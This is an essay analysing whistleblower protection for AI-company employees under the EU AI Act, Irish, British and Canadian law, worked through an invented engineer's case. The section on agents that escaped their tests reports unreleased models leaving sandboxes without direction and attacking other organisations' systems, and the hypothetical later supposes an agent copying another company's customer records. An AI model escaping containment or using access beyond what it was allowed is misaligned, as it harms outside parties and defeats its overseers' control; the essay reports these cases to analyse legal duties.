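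Article 55 contains the duties most relevant to a safety concern. They apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| Duty under Article 55 | Example of what an employee could report |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | The company skipped a planned test so that it could release the model on time |
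| Assess and reduce systemic risks | A manager removed a dangerous capability from the risk assessment |
| Document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay | The company knew that its model had helped to cause serious harm and told nobody |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | Contractors could copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |

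Koivula and Koch use the cybersecurity duty as their example. An employee who reports inadequate protection needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach.

A bad judgement is harder to report. Article 55 requires a company to assess and reduce risks, but does not specify how much risk is too much. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, finds that it gives some help to people planning an attack, adds a filter and releases it. An employee who thinks the filter barely works could call this a failure to reduce the risk, while the company would say that it had weighed the same evidence and disagreed. Whether she reasonably believed there was a breach might then depend on how bad the filter was.

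The directive also excludes some national security matters, particularly defence and security procurement. This could affect staff who work on military contracts.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish and in any official EU language. They can attach documents and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox.

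According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the matter is within its remit. It reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For the tool's first eight months, users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the directive did not automatically protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

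If only six people at an AI company saw a test result, a detailed report about it may identify its source, however well the AI Office encrypts its inbox. The office has also had to add staff, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

Using the tool is risky for workers in London because the AI Office is not a British regulator and would probably count as "anyone else" under section 43G. An engineer there would have to meet much the same conditions as for going to a newspaper. A tribunal might well find it reasonable to tell the authority that enforces the rule, but she would be safer if she had first reported the problem to her employer or a British prescribed person.

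A worker in Toronto could use the tool too, but section 425.1 of the Canadian Criminal Code protects only reports to people who enforce federal or provincial law.

### How Irish law gives effect to Article 87

On 21 July 2026, Ireland's president signed a separate Act to enforce the AI Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland's AI Office appointed* (2026). It established the AI Office of Ireland to co-ordinate existing regulators. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) lists four older Acts that the bill would amend, on subjects such as central banking and freedom of information. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 is not among them, so Irish workers seem to depend on that Act in its existing form.

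A small problem remains in how the 2014 Act defines a "breach" of EU law. According to the Law Reform Commission's text, the definition relies partly on the EU laws listed in the directive's Annex. The AI Act did not add itself to that Annex. Its full title names the laws it amends, and the Whistleblower Directive is not among them. An employer could therefore argue that breaking the AI Act is not a "breach" under the 2014 Act.

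The argument should rarely matter. EU regulations bind companies in Ireland directly, so a provider that ignores Article 55 is failing to comply with a legal obligation, which the 2014 Act lists as wrongdoing in its own right. A Dublin employee who reported it to her employer or to an Irish regulator would not need to rely on the term "breach". She might need to if she wrote directly to the EU's AI Office, because the Irish rule on reports to EU bodies concerns breaches of EU law. A judge would probably read that rule in light of Article 87. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on.

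The employee then has to find the right authority. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had no prescribed person for AI. Ministers have since amended the list of prescribed persons through the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026), so she should check the current version. If nobody on it covers her concern, she can still go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

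A worker who uses the complaints procedure in the new Irish legislation may not be protected by the Protected Disclosures Act 2014. The bill allowed anyone to complain about a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office of Ireland or another supervising authority, which could refer the complaint to Brussels, according to Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The 2014 Act protects a worker only if she uses one of its own routes. If she complains to a body that is not a prescribed person for that subject, she might have to meet the Act's stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

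### Agents that escaped from their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a closed test environment, without human direction. The models then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. A whistleblower would have an obvious reason to report such incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether the companies broke the AI Act.

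The Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that this exemption ends once a company deploys the model internally. On that view, a developer whose engineers use an unreleased model for their daily work may already owe duties under the Act. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a worker could report risks that arise only from internal use.

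Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the exemption plainly covers the escapes. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent breaks out of a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

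MLex (2026), a legal news service, had already collected other opinions in September. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters did not say what happens when a supposedly contained test reaches the real world by itself. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

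Scannell's reading fits the wording better for a model that nobody chose to release, but it has the odd result that the Act would not cover a company's weakest sandboxes.

On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, said that the AI Office had asked companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that breaks the Act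 can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

An employee does not have to predict who will win this dispute, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that she is reporting a breach. The Commission's position gives her those grounds if an agent has already escaped and attacked a company with customers in the EU. Article 87 protects her least a month earlier, when a warning would be most useful but she has only noticed that the sandbox is badly built. The Commission official said that the Act is not enforceable at that stage. She could reply that the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, but she would have to show why an escape was likely.

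### The United Kingdom and Canada

Neither the UK nor Canada appears to have passed a law on the most capable AI models. Existing British regulators deal with AI within their own fields, such as data protection or workplace safety. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes the UK's AI legislation as fragmented and recommends the EU's reporting tool as an example to follow.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would understand a technical report better than most regulators. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, some directed at real people and organisations. But developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to a report carried by Euronext, and it does not enforce any law against them. It also does not appear to be a prescribed person,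 so an engineer who sent it evidence might have to meet the stricter conditions of section 43G.

Canada's proposed federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, and no replacement appears to have become law. The Canadian AI Safety Institute does research rather than enforcement. An engineer in Toronto who wants to report a concern therefore has no AI statute to cite and no obvious official to contact.

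### Should the law protect warnings about lawful dangers?

The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that whistleblowing laws focus on illegal acts. This criticism applies more to American and Canadian law than to British and Irish law, which cover danger to health or safety even if no one has broken a rule. It still partly applies in Britain and Ireland to other risks, such as an AI system disrupting financial markets without injuring anyone.

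The Institute for Law & AI gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing that, after a little manipulation, it can give extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. California's general whistleblowing statute would not protect an employee who told the government, unless the release broke some law. In the EU, Article 55 would probably make such a release reportable if the model counted as having systemic risk.

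Legislators who want to protect reports of lawful dangers then have to decide how serious a danger must be. A draft of California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, required a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion of damage, through one of four listed routes. The institute objected that this would exclude a model that gave expert help with conventional explosives. It preferred a standard like Illinois's, which protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.

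Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, favour the same phrase in a proposed federal law, partly because American courts have interpreted it for three decades. They want to delete the bill's additional requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately, because an employer could point to any response, even a superficial one, and say that the employee had no protection. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because American case law on unvested shares is unsettled.

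The argument for secrecy is that AI employees know things that could do harm if disclosed. The Institute for Law & AI supports new protections, but warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's weights or algorithms by hiring someone who has access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it, so a badly drafted law might create the kind of danger whistleblowers want to prevent.

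Wilson and colleagues answer that an employee can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the model works. If she needs trade secrets to prove her point, she can give them to officials without revealing them to competitors. Their ideal law would void NDAs that block reports to the government but still prohibit disclosing trade secrets publicly. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch co-wrote both papers, and Koch also co-wrote the guide to the EU directive, so these sources' agreement on other points is not independent support.

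Trade secrecy is a weak argument against confidential reports to a competent regulator, but a much stronger one against publishing model weights or instructions for an attack. A law can reflect that difference by setting stricter conditions for public disclosure, as the British and Irish whistleblowing laws do. But this depends on having a regulator that can keep the information safe, understand it and act on it. Without one, a rule that allows disclosure only to officials can leave employees with nobody who can act on their report.

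## One safety concern tested under each law

Ruth is an invented engineer who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 she joined the local subsidiary of an American AI developer, signing an employment contract with the subsidiary and a share plan with the parent company in California. The contract forbids her to disclose non-public information or criticise the company. The share plan cancels her vested shares if she criticises anyone in the group, and it specifies Delaware law and Delaware courts.

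In the autumn, the parent began a three-week test of whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It stopped the test after nine days and released the model. Ruth told her manager that the unfinished part mattered most, and he replied that it would have added little. It is now December 2026, and she wants to tell someone else.

### A lawful risk, reported to a public body

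Suppose no law required the parent to finish the test. In London, Ruth might first think of reporting to the AI Security Institute, whose staff would understand her evidence. If that report is a protected disclosure, section 43J of the 1996 Act voids both promises in her employment contract so far as they would stop her from making it. Her concern qualifies as a danger to health or safety, which need not involve lawbreaking. It makes no difference that the test took place in California or that the parent, not the subsidiary, ended it.

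The difficulty is the recipient, because the institute probably counts as an outsider under section 43G. She has already told her employer and wants no money, so a tribunal would look at whether she reasonably believed her information was substantially true and whether it was reasonable to tell the institute. It would probably accept her decision to go to the institute, since government specialists are about the most cautious choice of outside recipient she could make.

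Telling the Health and Safety Executive might be safer. It is a prescribed person for risks to the public from work activities, though Ruth would have to reasonably believe that this includes a chatbot's answers about pathogens. She could also write to her MP, because MPs are prescribed persons for any subject that another prescribed person covers.

In Dublin she can report the concern to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. Section 23 of the Irish Act then voids both promises in her employment contract as they apply to that report, and it should void the share plan's penalty too.

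The Irish exclusion for wrongdoing that a worker has the job of detecting could leave her unprotected. It does not apply to the employer's own acts or omissions, but her employer, the subsidiary, could argue that it did nothing itself because the parent stopped the test. She could answer that she is reporting the decision to release an under-tested model, that investigating that decision was not her job, and that her employer knew of the problem and did not correct it. No reported Irish judgment appears to deal with this argument in a group of companies.

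In Toronto, no statute voids any of the three terms. If Ruth sent her evidence to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, she would have to rely on the judge-made public-interest defence. The same is true in Prince Edward Island. The result in Scotland is the same as in London because the 1996 Act covers the whole of Great Britain.

### The same facts, told to a journalist

In London, a disclosure to a newspaper also falls under section 43G, but it is much harder to show that the disclosure was reasonable. The High Court's decision in *Pertemps Medical Group Ltd v Ladak* (2020) is a warning, because the ban on criticism in that case was like Ruth's. Imraan Ladak, the former chief executive of a medical recruitment company, received about £129,000 when he left and a further £383,000 for his shares. He promised not to make "any adverse or derogatory comment" about the company. He later accused it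 of defrauding the National Health Service, reported it to the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, and emailed the allegations to many NHS trusts and other customers.

Mr Justice Pepperall held that truth was no defence to a claim for breach of such a promise. The agreement expressly allowed protected disclosures, so he had to consider whether the mass email was one. For the interim hearing, he assumed in Ladak's favour that the email met every condition of sections 43G and 43H except reasonableness. He thought a trial judge would probably find that making the disclosure was unreasonable, because the authority already had the allegations and Ladak seemed to have chosen the recipients to damage the business.

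The resulting order left Ladak free to contact the authority. Before making a protected disclosure to anyone else, he had to give the company's solicitors 14 days' notice, and he needed the court's permission if they objected. A worker under such an order cannot act on her own judgement that the law protects her, even though section 43J voids any contract term that would prevent her from making a protected disclosure.

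Ruth's case is better than Ladak's because she has not abused anyone, demanded money or written to the company's customers. But going to the institute and a newspaper in the same week would invite the same objection. She would have to explain why officials could not deal with the danger, perhaps because the institute has no power to withdraw a model that the public is already using. Her case would also be stronger if she gave the journalist the dates of the test but withheld the prompts that produced dangerous answers. If a judge still found the disclosure unreasonable, both promises in her contract would bind her.

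Irish law does not require the disclosure to be reasonable in all the circumstances. Because Ruth first reported to her manager, the law protects her in going to a journalist if nobody took appropriate action in time and she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true. The company would argue that her manager considered the point and gave a sensible answer. Ruth would reply that a one-line dismissal of a biological risk is not appropriate action. If she is right, section 23 probably voids the clauses. She could also argue that the danger to the public was imminent, but would then need evidence that the released model was likely to cause harm soon.

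In Toronto she would again need the public-interest defence. *Lion Laboratories*, the English case about faulty breath-testing devices, is a good precedent for her because the court allowed the defence even though the company had not committed serious wrongdoing. But an Ontario judge would not have to follow it, and might ask why she did not go to an official first. Neither Scotland nor Prince Edward Island has a statute that changes the result.

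### A breach of the EU AI Act

Suppose that cutting the test short broke the parent's duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to evaluate its model properly. That breach would help Ruth most in Dublin, where she can report a failure to comply with a legal obligation without having to show that the model endangers anyone. Section 23 voids all three terms for a report through a permitted channel. The duty falls on the parent as the model's provider, but neither the Irish Act nor the EU directive limits workers to reporting their own employer.

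The American share plan should not take away Ruth's protection under the directive. Koivula and Koch advise that someone based in the EU is covered when reporting breaches of EU law, even under a non-EU contract. They add that she may disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest. Ruth should therefore send the test schedule and the message ending it, but leave out the model's code.

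EU law can also help her in London, because Article 55 counts as a legal obligation even though it is not British law. Section 43J would therefore void the two promises in her employment contract so far as they stopped her making a protected disclosure about the breach. A disclosure to the EU's AI Office would be protected only if she met the conditions of section 43G. The conditions for disclosing to a British regulator are easier to meet, but the regulator might have no power over the breach.

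The change makes no difference in Toronto. Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code, which makes some retaliation a crime, concerns offences against federal or provincial law, not breaches of EU regulations.

### An AI agent breaks into another company

Suppose instead that Ruth watched an AI agent leave its test environment and copy customer records from another company's computers. Hacking offences generally require a person with a guilty state of mind, so there may be no offence if nobody directed the agent or knew what it was doing. An offence is more likely if a manager saw the intrusion and let it continue.

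In London she does not have to settle that question before speaking. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker can reasonably believe that somebody has committed an offence even if no such offence exists in law. She could also report a breach of data protection law to the Information Commission, which is a prescribed person on that subject. Section 43J would then void her two promises to the subsidiary. Under the common law, her contract also could not stop her from reporting a crime to the police.

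The company whose records the agent took may be the most urgent one to warn, but legal protection for warning it is not easy to get. The route for telling a person other than the employer covers someone responsible for the problem, not someone injured by it, so Ruth would again have to rely on section 43G. The disclosure would probably be reasonable if she gave the company only what it needed to secure its systems, especially if her employer was refusing to warn it.

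In Dublin, she could report the intrusion to the Commissioner or a suitable regulator, and section 23 would void the terms. She could tell the other company only if she met the Irish conditions for disclosure to outsiders, which the danger of further intrusions might satisfy.

The rules for victims of crime in England and Wales probably do not help Ruth, because the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* counts a witness as a victim only if the crime harmed her. She might qualify if the agent had emptied her bank account and someone had committed an offence by allowing it. An engineer in Edinburgh could not use those rules even then.

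A Toronto judge would be unlikely to enforce a contract that stopped the employee from reporting a crime to the police. But section 425.1 would probably not protect her job, because it does not cover a crime committed solely by the American parent, and an AI agent is not an employee. No Ontario or Prince Edward Island statute voids the secrecy clause itself.

### Harassment after she objects

Finally, suppose Ruth's manager responds to her objection by making sexual remarks about her in meetings. In London, according to CMS, she has been able to report sexual harassment as whistleblowing since April 2026, and section 43J voids any promise in her employment contract that would stop her making a protected disclosure about it. If the remarks amount to criminal harassment, section 17 also lets her tell the police, a lawyer, a doctor or her partner. Section 17 applies to her contract, which is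 recent enough, and to her share plan, because it covers agreements with anyone.

She gains less from section 202A, the coming rule on workplace harassment. The Prime Minister's Office promises that it will apply to "all new NDAs" from January 2027, so it will not cover her January 2026 contract. But if the company offers her a settlement in December, she could keep more freedom to speak by waiting to sign until the rule begins.

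If Ruth later signs a settlement, it may be unclear how much she can say about the safety test. Section 202A will protect "a disclosure of information relating to" the harassment, as well as information about the employer's response. Ruth could say that the remarks began after she complained about an unfinished test, since that explains why they happened. She probably could not rely on section 202A to publish the test results. For disclosures that fall between these examples, a court would have to decide how much of the safety dispute "relates to" the harassment.

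If the manager had shouted at her without mentioning her sex or any other protected characteristic, Section 202A would not cover it. But her original complaint was probably a protected disclosure to her employer, in which case bullying her for making it is unlawful retaliation. She could seek compensation and, if the public interest test was met, report the retaliation as a breach of a legal obligation.

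In Scotland, the whistleblowing rules apply to the employee. The UK Government says section 202A will also apply there to new agreements. The extra protection for victims of crime does not extend to Scotland.

She is freest to talk about the harassment in Dublin. Section 14B, Ireland's ban on NDAs about harassment and discrimination, covers agreements made since November 2024, including her employment contract, so she may tell anybody about her complaint and the company's response. If she later wants a confidential settlement, the agreement must state which disclosures it cannot prohibit, according to the text published by the Irish Statute Book.

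Section 14B might even help with the safety concern. Ruth's promise about non-public information covers harassment complaints as well as the test. If the whole promise is void, and not just its application to harassment, she is no longer bound by contract to keep the test secret. The point appears to be untested, but a judge would probably look for a narrower reading, because that would be a startling result for a law about discrimination. Even if the whole promise were void, Ruth would still owe the duty of confidence that courts infer without a contract.

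Ontario has no statute that voids a private employer's NDA about harassment. Prince Edward Island's Act would not void the clauses she signed when she joined. If she settled her complaint there, a clause hiding the sexual remarks or even the shouting would be enforceable only if she wanted it and it met the Act's five conditions.

### The results in December 2026

In this table, "contract terms" means the secrecy and non-criticism promises to the subsidiary. Each term falls only for the disclosure described.

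| Situation | London | Dublin | Toronto | Scotland or Prince Edward Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful risk, told to a public body | Contract terms void under section 43J if the report meets section 43F or 43G; share plan uncertain | Contract terms and share penalty void under section 23 | Nothing voids them | No change |
| Lawful risk, told to a journalist | Contract terms void under section 43J only if going to the press was reasonable; share plan uncertain | Contract terms and share penalty probably void under section 23 | Nothing voids them; public-interest defence possible | No change |
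| Breach of the EU AI Act | Contract terms void under section 43J; the EU AI Office counts as an outsider; share plan uncertain | Contract terms and share penalty void under section 23 | Nothing voids them | No change |
| AI agent's break-in | Contract terms void under section 43J for a protected disclosure; common law allows reports of crime to the police | Contract terms and share penalty void under section 23 | No statute voids them; a judge would probably allow a report of crime to the police | No change unless the crime harmed her; section 17 does not cover Scotland |
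| Sexual harassment after she objects | Contract terms void under section 43J for a protected disclosure; if it is a crime, section 17 also covers the share plan, for listed recipients | Contract terms void under section 14B, whoever she tells; share plan depends on section 23 | Nothing voids them | Scotland: no section 17. Prince Edward Island: settlement clause void unless she wanted it and it meets the conditions |

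### Whether the parent is her employer

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies to an agreement between "a worker and his employer". Ruth's employer is the subsidiary, but her share plan is with the parent. On the simplest reading, the section does not affect the plan, and the parent can keep its ban on criticism by putting it in a separate document. A company might do this without intending to evade the law, since American technology companies commonly grant shares to foreign staff through the parent.

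English judges have been willing to disregard that structure in a different setting. James Petter worked for the English subsidiary of EMC, an American company, and received shares under the parent's stock plan. When he left to join a competitor, EMC sued in Massachusetts to rescind awards, according to a summary by the University of Aberdeen. *Petter v EMC* (2015) concerned whether EU rules that let employers sue workers only in the workers' home courts applied to the parent.

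EMC's paperwork expressly said that the award created no service relationship with the parent. Gowling WLG explains that the High Court still treated the parent as a party to Petter's employment contract, because the award was so closely connected to his job. The High Court refused to block the American case, but the Court of Appeal blocked it, as RPC's *The effectiveness of a US exclusive jurisdiction clause* describes. The Court of Appeal followed *Samengo-Turner* (2007), in which employees had obtained a similar order over a bonus plan with a New York jurisdiction clause.

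Ruth could argue by analogy that her share plan was part of her pay, so the parent is her employer for this purpose too. The analogy is imperfect because those judges were interpreting an EU regulation meant to protect employees from litigation abroad, whereas section 43J uses the definitions in a British statute. A judge might also think that Parliament could have written "any agreement" if it had meant to include other companies in the group.

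Ruth may have a better argument under the extended definition of "worker" in whistleblowing law. It covers someone whom one organisation supplies to work for another, and treats whichever organisation substantially determines that person's terms as an employer. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor employed by an NHS trust could try to show that the body arranging his training was also his employer under this rule, because more than one organisation could substantially determine his terms. If Ruth's subsidiary supplied her to a research team that the parent company directed, she could argue that the parent was also her employer.

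An engineer has a reasonable argument if they take daily instructions from California and the parent sets their pay, but not if they work for a largely independent British office. No reported judgment appears to have applied *Day* to a parent company's share plan under section 43J.

Irish law avoids the problem because section 23 covers agreements with anyone. Ruth does not have to prove anything about the corporate structure to challenge the share plan. She would have to if she relied on section 14B, which covers agreements between an employer and an employee.

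The new British rules differ on whether they cover the plan. Section 202A may not, because it has the same limit as section 43J. The replacement rule for victims of crime would cover it, but that rule protects information about the response to a crime only if a party to the agreement made that response. The other party to Ruth's plan is the parent company, so this part of the rule would not free her from the plan's penalty for criticising the subsidiary's investigation.

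### Whether losing shares "precludes" disclosure

Even if a judge accepts that section 43J covers the share plan, the parent company can still argue that the plan lets Ruth speak and only stops rewarding her if she does. Popplewell reasoned similarly in the BlueBay case, which concerned lost fund units.

The plan's wording could matter. If Ruth promises not to criticise the group and loses her shares for breaking the promise, section 43J voids the promise for a protected disclosure, so the parent cannot take her shares for breach. If the plan instead says that shares last only while the holder has made no criticism, there is no promise to void, and she has to persuade the judge that the condition itself "purports to preclude" her from speaking.

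Her best argument is that Parliament wanted to stop employers from using contracts to block protected disclosures, and the threat of losing several years' pay can do that as effectively as a ban. If a judge accepted the parent's distinction, employers could avoid the section by changing a few words in their contracts.

The parent could argue against her that the original section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act included a separate power over financial consequences, which Parliament would not have needed if a ban on terms that "preclude" disclosure already covered those consequences. That is a fair argument about the meaning of "preclude", but Parliament passed section 17 twenty-six years after section 43J, and drafters sometimes add a power only to remove doubt.

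Unlike the fund manager in the BlueBay case, Ruth has shares that have vested, so she can invoke the rule against penalties. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), a term triggered by a breach has been a penalty if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The Supreme Court in that case upheld terms under which the seller of a business lost the unpaid instalments of the price after competing with the buyer, which should worry Ruth. But a buyer has a legitimate interest in preventing competition, whereas a company has none in preventing disclosures that Parliament has chosen to protect. The penalty rule would not help her if the plan contained a bare condition, because there would be no breach.

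If both arguments fail, she can claim compensation for retaliation. But British law allows this claim only against her employer, her co-workers and her employer's agents, and the company cancelling the shares is her employer's parent. She might be able to show that the subsidiary asked the parent to cancel them, or that the parent is itself her employer under the extended definition. Otherwise she may have nobody to sue under the Act, even though her loss is clear.

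The argument over "preclude" hardly matters in Dublin, because section 23 of the Irish Act also voids terms that "restrict" a protected disclosure. The Act forbids an employer to cause or permit someone else to penalise a worker, so the subsidiary could be liable if it let the parent penalise Ruth. She could also sue the parent directly, because the Act lets her claim damages from any person who causes her detriment as a result of a protected disclosure.

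In Toronto, Ruth could rely only on general law. Ontario's Courts of Justice Act lets a judge grant relief against penalties and forfeitures on fair terms, and she could ask for her shares back on that basis. Relief would be at the judge's discretion, and she could not point to a statute providing that employees should be free to raise safety concerns.

### American law and American courts

The choice of Delaware law would not, by itself, take Ruth's employment outside the British Act, because section 204 makes it irrelevant which country's law otherwise governs a person's employment. Section 43J would still apply in a British court even if the subsidiary put a Delaware choice-of-law clause in her employment contract.

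She also has to fall within the Act's territorial reach. Under *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the Act usually covers employees who work in Great Britain, so an engineer working in London meets this requirement. Someone who lives and works abroad needs a much stronger connection with Great Britain and its employment law. If the company moved Ruth to San Francisco for two years, her British protection could become doubtful during the period when she learned most about the parent's testing.

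To decide which law governs the share plan, a British or Irish court would use the EU's Rome I Regulation. Ireland applies it directly, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Under Article 8, an employment contract's choice of law cannot remove certain protections the employee would have without that choice. These are the protections that the parties cannot contract out of under the law that would otherwise apply, usually the law of the place where the employee works. If the share plan counts as part of Ruth's employment contract, the Delaware clause cannot remove those protections.

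If a court treated the plan as an ordinary investment contract, she would have to rely on Article 9. It allows a court to apply its own country's rules if they are so important to the public interest that they override any choice of law. A whistleblowing rule looks like a good candidate, particularly in Ireland, where it implements an EU directive. No court appears to have ruled, in a reported decision, on whether section 43J or section 23 meets that standard. Even if section 43J did, an agreement with the parent would still not be one with "his employer" under that section.

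A Delaware judge would not have to approach these questions in the same way. Delaware's Supreme Court has become willing to enforce forfeiture terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v Ainslie* (2024) it enforced an agreement that withheld money from former partners who competed, and in *LKQ v Rutledge* (2024) it extended that approach to an employee's share awards. Both cases concerned competition, and a court might refuse on public policy grounds to enforce forfeiture against a whistleblower. Still, their reasoning resembles Popplewell's. Ruth would also be asking a foreign judge to apply a British or Irish statute instead of the law chosen in the contract.

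She may be able to stop the parent from suing her there. Such claims can be large. McDermott's *Ruling on UK Executive's Lawsuit Involving U.S.-Based Stock Option Plan* reports that EMC was seeking $2.3 million from its former executive. The EU rule in *Petter* no longer applies in London, but section 15C of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 contains a similar one. It generally lets an employer sue an employee only in the part of the UK where she lives, and a clause agreed before the dispute cannot remove that protection. Whether an American parent counts as an employer under section 15C would again be a central question.

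The EU rule still applies in Ireland. Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal rules that an exclusive jurisdiction clause*, a response to *Petter*, suggested that the principles in that case might apply equally there, but an Irish judge would not have to follow *Petter*.

An injunction against suing is of limited use when the parent already controls the shares. The parent can cancel them in its own records in California without going to court, and Ruth then has to start a case. If the parent counts as her employer, she can probably sue it where she works. She would still need the American parent to obey the judgment, or need to find assets to enforce it against.

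Companies can also send disputes to private arbitration. In *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025), a worker said he had reported the abuse of staff. In 2021, after he had left, the company began arbitration against him in Singapore for breaching a confidentiality agreement. It sought a sum fixed in advance by the contract, according to Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing: what qualifies as an unlawful detriment?*. The worker claimed that starting the arbitration was itself retaliation.

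The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the company was immune, because the law generally protects people from being sued over what they do in legal proceedings. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the worker's statutory protection overrides that immunity when the employer starts proceedings because of a protected disclosure. The Supreme Court later refused permission to appeal further, according to a correction published with 11KBW's *Rita Dias and Paddy Halliday discuss judicial proceedings immunity*.

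*Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy* (2026), a commentary by the accountancy firm Sopher + Co, goes a little too far in concluding that employers cannot bypass section 43J through arbitration. The decision lets a worker claim compensation in Britain, which should make employers hesitate, but it does not oblige an arbitrator in Singapore to apply section 43J. If the parent brought the case, Ruth would also have to connect its decision to do so to her employer before she could claim.

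In Toronto, she could cite *Uber Technologies v Heller* (2020) against an oppressive forum clause. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold a driver to a clause that required arbitration in the Netherlands and an upfront payment of about US$14,500. The judges considered how little power he had to negotiate and how large the fee was compared with his earnings. An engineer with valuable shares and access to a lawyer would find it harder to show the same unfairness.

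American law could sometimes protect a worker in Toronto better than Canadian law does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. Ruth does the kind of work the law was written for, and her employer's parent company is Californian. But American employment statutes often do not protect people who work abroad, and it is untested whether this one covers an engineer employed by a Canadian subsidiary. The parent company could also cite the Delaware clause to argue that it does not.

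### Proving a reasonable belief about future harm

Ruth's most basic problem may be her evidence. She knows that the parent stopped a test, but not whether the model is dangerous. For an injury to occur, the model must have the capability, its safeguards must fail, and somebody must want to use it and succeed, and each of these steps is uncertain.

British law protects a report that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" in this part of the Act means more probable than not. Few engineers could say that a model would probably cause a biological attack.

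However, Ruth does not have to say that people will probably be hurt, because the Act uses the word *endangered*. A lift with a faulty brake endangers its passengers even if most journeys end safely. She could argue that releasing a model that gives effective help with weapons puts people in danger now, before anybody misuses it. The company would answer that almost every technology carries some risk and that Parliament cannot have meant to include remote risks. A tribunal would have to decide how probable a very large disaster must be before the risk counts as danger. No reported British or Irish judgment appears to have decided this for an AI model.

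Ruth's belief has to be reasonable for someone in her position. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2012), which concerned a surgeon, the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained that a tribunal expects more of an insider with expert knowledge than of a layperson. This helps Ruth if her training lets her see a risk that others would miss, but it hurts her if she failed to check an obvious alternative explanation that a competent tester would have checked.

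What happened in those nine days could decide the matter. Suppose the record shows that volunteers without scientific training completed five of fourteen steps with the model's help, that their results were still improving, and that the company's safety policy required a full test if volunteers completed more than four steps. Ruth can then point to facts that tend to show danger. If the volunteers completed no steps and she just prefers longer tests, she has only a professional disagreement.

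Writing down her reasoning before she speaks would help Ruth, because a sensible fear can look foolish in hindsight. In the *Pertemps* case, the High Court was willing to assume for the interim hearing that Ladak had made qualifying disclosures, but the judge, Pepperall, also said that the papers before him contained no evidence of fraud. If Ruth discloses her concern outside her employer, she must reasonably believe that her information is *substantially true*. A sober account of what the test found and what it did not cover is easier to defend than a claim that the model will kill people.

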